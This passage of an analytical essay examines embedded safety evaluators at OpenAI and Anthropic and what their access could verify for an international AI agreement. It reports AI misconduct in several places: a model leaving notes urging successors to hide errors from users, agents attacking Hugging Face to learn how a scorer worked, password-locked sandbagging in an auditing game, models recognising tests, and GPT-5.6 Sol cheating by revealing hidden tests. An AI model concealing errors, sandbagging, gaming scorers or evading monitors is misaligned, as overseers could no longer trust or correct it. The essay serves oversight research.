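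Their method is to test claims. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, the organisation had proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify what a developer claims about its safety. The pilot applies this to four claims about subversion, which here means a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors:

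1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations, and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The first claim concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a score, or reward, for each attempt. Training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. If a model scored better by hiding a mistake than by admitting it, it would learn to hide mistakes. For example, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave notes advising future versions of itself to conceal errors from users.

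To test the claim, Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, along with the results of training runs and the available reasoning and rewards. It can also query checkpoints from different stages of training. Evaluators could look for attempts in which concealment raised the score, then query successive checkpoints to find out when the tendency to conceal appeared. OpenAI has also promised computing power for independent tests, and records of its interventions in training and of the behaviour its monitors flagged.

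The fourth claim supports the third, because searching internal logs for signs of subversion would mean little if a model could plan it without leaving a trace in its chain of thought. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims.

The pilot follows fairly closely from the case Apollo Research made in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The essay warns that, long before release, a misaligned model might start running unauthorized copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training. It also argues that much of the risk depends on company procedures, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model. The four claims deal with internal use and monitoring, but a finding about procedures would come up only if it bore on one of them.

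**METR** plans two assessments at OpenAI, with a narrower remit than it has at Anthropic. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints from the run and read records of the model's attempts and of what the monitors flagged. OpenAI promised in its announcement, quoted in thezvi, that METR will choose its own priorities within the selected run and the "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". In the second, METR will test OpenAI's monitoring, as it did in a recent exercise, but METR and OpenAI had reached only a preliminary agreement on this assessment.

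OpenAI chose the run, and however thoroughly METR examines it, METR can't establish that it was the largest without looking at the others. Under a treaty, such an assessment could show that a company's statements about one run are correct, but not that the company had declared every run.

**Transluce** will examine the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training, to find what they miss and how to improve them. Mother Jones reports that Transluce has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

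**Goodfire** works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs and trace unwanted behaviour to its cause. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. Better debugging may make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that helps fix a model is poorly placed to certify it to others.

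### What OpenAI can withhold or remove

Press summaries of the OpenAI agreements differ partly because OpenAI can limit what evidence Apollo sees and, separately, what evidence Apollo later publishes.

Apollo's access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods. Even within that scope, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. Mother Jones reports these grounds. UA.News adds that OpenAI has committed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, which Mother Jones does not mention.

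According to Apollo's own summary, quoted in thezvi, OpenAI's second power is to request redactions of confidential information from the reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Again, it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and can list the questions it was unable to assess. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential to the pilot.

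The promise about unfavourable findings would be hard to enforce. Evidence that a model learned to lie from a reward is unfavourable, but it also reveals a detail of OpenAI's training methods, which the company could reasonably treat as intellectual property. An evaluator would have to prove that OpenAI withheld the evidence to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect trade secrets. The right to describe the gap is probably more useful in practice, because Apollo can use it without proving OpenAI's motives.

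OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone who is not on the list approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But the company would still hear first if an employee who is not on the list wanted to raise a concern quietly.

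Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations based only on what an employee said. It must either confirm it independently or obtain a company attestation, a formal statement by OpenAI that what the employee said is true.

Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that his team switched off a monitor for a weekend to speed up an experiment. Apollo can search the monitoring records for a gap and, subject to redaction, publish any it finds. If the records are missing or outside its scope, it can ask OpenAI to attest to what the engineer said. An attestation would commit the company to the statement, so OpenAI could not later dismiss it as hearsay. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers still wouldn't know whether the engineer was mistaken or the company was hiding something.

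Such a rule is reasonable because employees misremember things and repeat rumours. But some of the most important information in an investigation, such as who knew about a failure before a release, may exist only in people's memories. OpenAI decides whether the public hears the substance of that information.

### METR's proposals and the two contracts

Publication was the hardest subject in the negotiations. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said the problem keeps returning because information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's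 risks.

METR published its position on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A proposal from the same month on how to assess the alignment of unreleased models would give experimenters more technical access. Ideally, they would have code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones, including training code and the company's simulation tools. The table compares these proposals with the terms METR obtained at Anthropic and those Apollo obtained at OpenAI.

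| | METR's proposals | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Experiments on unreleased models | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Selected public and unreleased models, with checkpoints |
| Code, documents and messages | The code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have | Internal tools on a par with the risk assessment teams; no customer data or privileged material, and architecture only by special approval | Code, data and training records relevant to four claims; no access to internal messages, according to a critic |
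| Staff | Private interviews | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | Timely | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof |
| Redaction | Openness about what the developer removed | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute a redaction publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

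Anthropic's terms come close to METR's proposals, apart from the excluded categories. Amodei promised ongoing access, while Apollo's pilot contract ends after four months. If an agreement imposed a waiting period on every new model, a verifier would need to be present each time a model was ready, which a four-month visit can't guarantee.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the scope of its agreement with METR would be "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". METR therefore works for two competing developers on unequal terms, and readers can't assume that its reports investigate both in the same depth.

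### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics quickly compared the November agreements with that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in the Boise State Public Radio story that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," she added, referring to the messaging service OpenAI's staff use for work. She thinks interviews and messages matter because colleagues point out what an investigator has overlooked.

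Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had done anything voluntarily, but he concluded that the scheme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI linked the scheme to the White House accord, which is much less demanding, and didn't mention the pledge of 12 September. Mowshowitz allows that OpenAI has plausibly kept its word under the accord, but the omission made him suspect a retreat from the stronger promise.

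Former OpenAI safety researchers objected too. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* summarises an X post by Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to the article, Korbak thinks the scheme is incompatible with Altman's pledge because it treats auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Pravda.ru is a weak source, but the complaint is consistent with the published terms. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes a similar criticism and adds that in many cases the company approves each member of an assessor's team.

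Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, responded on X that the company is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use, and that it chose the ones that matter most for assessing safety claims. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the public radio reporters that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

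Ahmad's point has some force. Training records with rewards and reasoning are sensitive, and many OpenAI employees may never see them. But the critics mainly object that the assessors can't follow a question wherever it leads. An employee who finds a strange result in one training run can ask a colleague whether it happened in another. Apollo would first have to check whether the second run was in scope and the colleague was on the list. Assessors with deep access within a fixed scope can establish whether a particular claim is true, but to search for undeclared activity they would need to be free to look outside that scope.

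Raila's reply is less convincing. Formal standards may not exist, but Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier, and METR had published its proposals. OpenAI had at least one working example and chose something narrower. OpenAI's statement does not rule out later phases that come closer to what Altman promised.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot in February and March 2026, and both signed the accord. METR also names Amazon among the companies that have worked with it on pilot risk assessments. xAI has given METR access to models and free tokens for its research, and it also signed the accord, under its newer name. None of these companies seems to have brought evaluators in to work inside the company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. Under the accord, each of them must still have some form of outside assessment, but they can choose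 which.

METR's list of partners contains no Chinese developer, and no Chinese company signed the accord. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, estimates its V4 model is three to six months behind the best in the world. An agreement between the United States and China on the pace of AI development would have to cover companies that close to the frontier. All the embedded evaluators are currently in American companies, so Americans checking whether DeepSeek was keeping to a limit would still have to rely on satellites, customs records and informants.

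## What embedded evaluators have established so far

The contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October and November are too recent to judge by their results. METR's earlier work gives a better idea of what evaluators can establish from inside a company. Under several separate agreements, METR examined internal records, unreleased models and accounts given by staff.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

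METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) was based on the most extensive access so far. METR asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research, and whether anything was about to slow it down. An agreement on the pace of automated AI R&D would raise much the same questions.

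This project was separate from the embedded programme that Anthropic announced in October and had begun well before it, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also had weaker rights, because Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, whereas the October terms limit redactions to narrow categories.

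METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is nearly 140 person-days, far more than the Hugging Face investigators had but far fewer than Apollo plans to spend at OpenAI.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes at length METR's summary of the data it received. Anthropic supplied test scores for internal models, training compute figures, measures of how efficient its algorithms had become, headcounts, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI systems had done on their own. METR also held about 15 interviews on a wide range of agreed subjects, excluding the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused a few requests for information. The summary doesn't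 mention general access to staff messages, but Anthropic redacted the detailed list of what it shared, so readers can't be certain what was on it.

Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data, analysed it and met METR frequently. METR believes that nobody at the company knew more about measuring the acceleration. Their help probably saved weeks of work, but it also meant that METR relied for much of its evidence on employees of the company it was assessing. Inspectors who expected deception would have wanted to extract the data themselves.

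The data covered three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that training ended in July for the model codenamed Model 2, in August to September for Model 3, and in September to October for Model 4. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the models itself. It had the scores and some sample tasks and answers, but could not rerun the tests.

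### How METR reached "around twice"

In the central measurement, METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score.

In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If it used to rise by 10 points a year, it would now rise by 19.

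Brinsa explains that this interval reflects only the error in each model's score, so the real uncertainty is wider. Under different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

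Access to unreleased models noticeably affected METR's estimate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models it could include. The scores of the later internal models also make it less likely that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. The public models alone left that explanation open. An outsider who waited for each release would have been months behind.

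METR considered interviews and internal data as well as the benchmark result, and concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most people on the project held this view, but some disagreed. The result went against METR's expectations, because research usually brings diminishing returns and a large acceleration would probably need a large increase in some input other than computing power.

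METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present increase, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the rate has doubled and AI supplies 80 per cent of the extra progress, Anthropic without AI would now be advancing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The interviews were suggestive but inconsistent. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight. A researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait a week for the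 chips to run it, and faster work isn't necessarily useful.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its final conclusion. A team that left after three weeks might well have published a different one.

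For an agreement, the width of the estimate matters more than its midpoint. If a treaty barred developers from advancing faster than 1.5 times their historical rate, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would include both compliance and a large breach. METR also warns that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates may have risen further very recently. Even with excellent access, evaluators would struggle to enforce a numerical limit on the rate of progress.

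### What happened to the full report

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. Before publication, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's statement at the top of the public version. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

The redacted material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also allowed to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, and they did. Some redactions were hard to describe because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to protect.

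Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish defended the decision in a public post, which ETV Bharat reproduced. He conceded that Anthropic had removed a great deal and that this would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to check. But he argued that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR.

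His argument is serious. If the redacted pages list which research tasks Anthropic has automated most successfully and how much each contributed, a competitor could use them to copy the best ideas and skip the failures. But those details would also be the best evidence for METR's claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, and without them readers have to take the 80 per cent figure on trust. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

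Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also withdrew part of the project midway, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, and METR could only tell its readers about the withdrawal. Under a treaty, though, a cancelled check would be a warning sign, and inspectors would need the right to insist that it go ahead.

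METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

### Four companies in one month

Earlier in the year, METR had tried a broader design for its Frontier Risk Report, studying Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence roughly into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them).

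The evaluators tested the models that the companies shared, including on open-ended challenges that took a good deal of planning. The companies also described how they used and monitored agents, and reported some incidents privately. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), information about the models' architecture was crucial to establishing that each company's most capable model could not carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads the text has a fair chance of noticing a harmful plan. METR's embedded team at Anthropic now needs special approval to see some information, including the models' architecture.

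On other points, METR relied on what the companies told it. For example, they said they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training might make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. METR had reason to believe the four companies, which had volunteered for the exercise, but a state checking a rival could not accept such a statement without looking at the training code.

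METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial test scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

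The companies had less control over this report than Anthropic had over the November report. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft one week before publication but had no right to approve it, and METR made only minor edits in response to their comments. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

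METR disclosed that any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when the findings looked bad. METR also acknowledged that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

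Companies could also ask METR to anonymise information about them. That is a tolerable compromise in a report on the state of an industry, but it would defeat the purpose of verification. A state that learned only that one of four developers had switched off a safeguard would not know who had broken their promise. A treaty would also have to require that the other parties be told of any exit.

Outside evaluators spent three weeks testing internal monitoring at Anthropic and three more at OpenAI. They found previously unknown weaknesses at both companies, according to METR's *Updates*.

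### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, investigators used access to explain the attack. On 28 July METR published a proposal on what questions outside investigations of such incidents should answer, what access they might need and how investigators should share their findings. On 26 August it released its own brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

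METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

Hugging Face could probably have learned from its own systems that somebody had broken in, but the messages between agents, and the reasoning behind them, were in OpenAI's records. The investigation is therefore good evidence that outsiders with access can reconstruct an incident quickly. Its figures should be fairly reliable if the logs are complete. Its explanation of what the agents were trying to do is less certain, because it depends on how the investigators interpreted what the agents wrote.

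The investigators also had the advantage of already knowing that the attack had happened, so they only had to explain it. A treaty inspector might have to find incidents first. California alleges 80 incidents at OpenAI, and six days on site would not have been enough to search for the other 79. If a treaty required developers to report incidents, inspectors would need continuing access to monitoring logs to find any that a developer left out.

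METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September about the incident and similar patterns across the industry.

### When the developer selects the evidence

METR has also reviewed several reports in which Anthropic makes the case for its own safety. In these reviews, Anthropic chooses the argument and most of the evidence, and METR judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

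The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against the company's wishes. METR read the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and a critique by an internal Anthropic team. It then asked for more information, including how Anthropic had checked its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

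METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" to confirm the assumptions that mattered most to the argument. Such a checklist offers modest protection because it makes problems harder to hide by simply not mentioning them. Once an evaluator asks about a problem directly, the company can keep hiding it only by refusing to answer or lying, and either could damage the company later.

The first draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic revised its report in response to many of them, and the final review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but still thought Anthropic was too confident that the model could not hide its reasoning, since simple misaligned reasoning might not need to be written out. Anthropic made only small redactions and marked each one where it occurred. METR compared the redacted and unredacted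 versions and found the redactions reasonable.

This peer review was useful and probably improved the report, but it was not verification. METR acknowledged when it published the review that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". A dishonest developer could have left the worst test result out of both versions, and METR would have found nothing missing when it compared them.

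Later reviews were mixed. METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and thought it generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR concluded that the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions.

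The February report contained no specific redactions for METR to assess. But it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a survey that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not examine whether it was appropriate to leave them out. Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but when a company writes only a summary, they cannot tell where information is missing.

METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report during its eleven weeks at the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models existing on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

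The embedded evaluators had a private version of Anthropic's risk report to compare with the public one. The public version described a considerable speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

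Anthropic's public sentence may have been true, but it would have given readers a different idea of the company's position from the one its staff held. This is perhaps the best example so far of what deep access adds to a review. A verifier who saw only the public sentence could have criticised its reasoning, but could not have known that the company's private estimate was so close to the threshold.

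### What a foreign government could rely on

A Chinese official who read the November assessment would learn that METR, an American non-profit, believes Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as before. He would also learn how unsure METR is and which kinds of evidence it cannot show. He would have to trust METR to accept its conclusion without seeing that evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions applies to him more than to almost anyone, because a rival state's developers are among the last people an American company would want to help.

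A suspicious official would have trouble deciding whether Anthropic would rather look faster than it is or slower. The finding was awkward for the company because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown, and people tend to believe an admission that hurts whoever makes it. But fast progress also attracts investors, and KSL reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Fast progress could also discourage competitors.

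The American government is in a stronger position than foreign governments because Anthropic works in its jurisdiction. Thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company, which could give legislators the full report. No foreign parliament has that power over an American company.

Embedded evaluators can publish dates much more easily than measurements of algorithmic progress. Anthropic let METR publish the months in which the three unreleased models finished training, presumably because competitors can learn very little from a date about how to build a model. METR also placed unreleased models on a timeline by the day each became available to most employees. Checking a waiting period would require similar records, but for a 14-day wait the parties would need exact days and evidence that nobody had used the model earlier. Negotiators would therefore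 probably do better to write clauses about dates, counts and yes-or-no questions than about rates of improvement.

The table applies the cases to the five kinds of clause an agreement might contain. The last column assumes the other state trusts the evaluators to be honest but can read only what they published.

| Clause | Evidence an embedded team could gather | Case so far | Strength of the conclusion |
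|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | Computing records for each run, and the division of chips between projects | METR saw compute figures at Anthropic; Anthropic dropped the check of how it divided its computing power | Weak. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, but it did not test whether any run was missing |
| Capability threshold | Tests of internal models, with their chains of thought | METR tested the models that four companies shared | Moderate for those models. It depends on the companies having shared their strongest |
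| Required safeguards | Attempts to defeat the safeguards, and monitoring records | METR lists the three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI | Strong that weaknesses existed. Weak on repairs: OpenAI announced fixes for the most serious, which METR had not verified when Bot Mutiny reported them |
| Limit on the pace of automated AI R&D | Dates of internal use, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic | Potentially strong for a waiting period, which nobody has yet tested. Weak for a numerical speed limit |
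| Incident reporting | Logs of what agents did and wrote, to compare with the developer's reports | METR investigated the Hugging Face attack | Fairly strong for an incident that is already public. Weak for incidents that the developer has not disclosed |

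## What tests of a model can and cannot prove

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic without permission to run the company's unreleased models. Permission would have helped, but even evaluators who can run a model as often as they like and examine its internals can't fully establish what it can do or how it will behave after they leave.

A single success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators gave it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts. Finding out what a model can do takes time that evaluators often don't have. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release, received four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. The European Code and a voluntary standard among evaluators both suggest at least 20 business days. A rival state would have good reason to discount a four-day test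 that found no dangerous abilities.

### Models that hold back

A model may underperform because the evaluator failed to elicit its full ability, but it may also do so deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give any of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the evaluators.

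A blue team, which didn't know how the red team had trained the five models, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it found the second sandbagging model but still got three of the five wrong, which is slightly worse than random guessing would do on average.

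Treaty inspectors might face much the same task. A state that wanted to hide a capability could train its model as the red team did, and the inspectors wouldn't have the password. Taylor and colleagues say their game represents a malicious developer, and that such models may be harder to catch than ones that learn to sandbag by accident. But they had only one blue team and a handful of models, so the game can't provide a reliable detection rate.

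A model might also deliberately underperform on tests without anyone training it to. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility of a model doing this to make its own release more likely or to escape closer monitoring.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that holds back only in tests has to recognise them. The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it in 12 models by showing each one transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asking which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest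 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Inspectors on both sides of an agreement would therefore have to deal with models that can recognise tests.

Models are less likely to say they might be in a test when nobody asks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent.

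A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic used tools that read the internal activity of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts these readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about which way the choices changed, or by how much.

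Models can behave worse in a safety test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Many people worry about the opposite problem, that models behave well only under observation.

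One likely reason is that the models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling a model what the test measured made a significant difference, while telling it only that it was in a test did not.

Eight days later, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a tentative result that points the other way. A line describing the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The two findings may be compatible, because the line hints at what the test measures. But evaluators can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount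 to every score, because the error can go either way and may change from one version of a model to the next.

### Three results for one model

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it would be to enforce a limit on a test score. METR estimated the model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long humans need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

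METR (2026) detected more cheating in one model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests used to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such attempts.

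| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given; well beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

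If a treaty banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, the developer would cite the first row and a rival state would cite the third. The confidence intervals would not settle the dispute, because under either of the first two methods the model would pass if inspectors had to show that the whole interval lay above 24 hours, and fail if the developer had to show that it lay below. A test whose tasks all take people a day or less provides little evidence about such a limit anyway.

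The parties could agree in advance on how to score cheating, but both options have drawbacks. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that steals an answer might also have been able to work it out. It would also give a developer close to the limit a reason to leave the cheating uncorrected. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although the ability to break into the marking system is itself worrying. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the treaty would have to specify the prompts and tasks too. Developers could then train their models to do badly on those tasks.

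### What a clean record excludes

An agreement might also require that agents almost never act outside their instructions. To verify this, evaluators have to estimate how often a rare violation happens, even though they may never see one.

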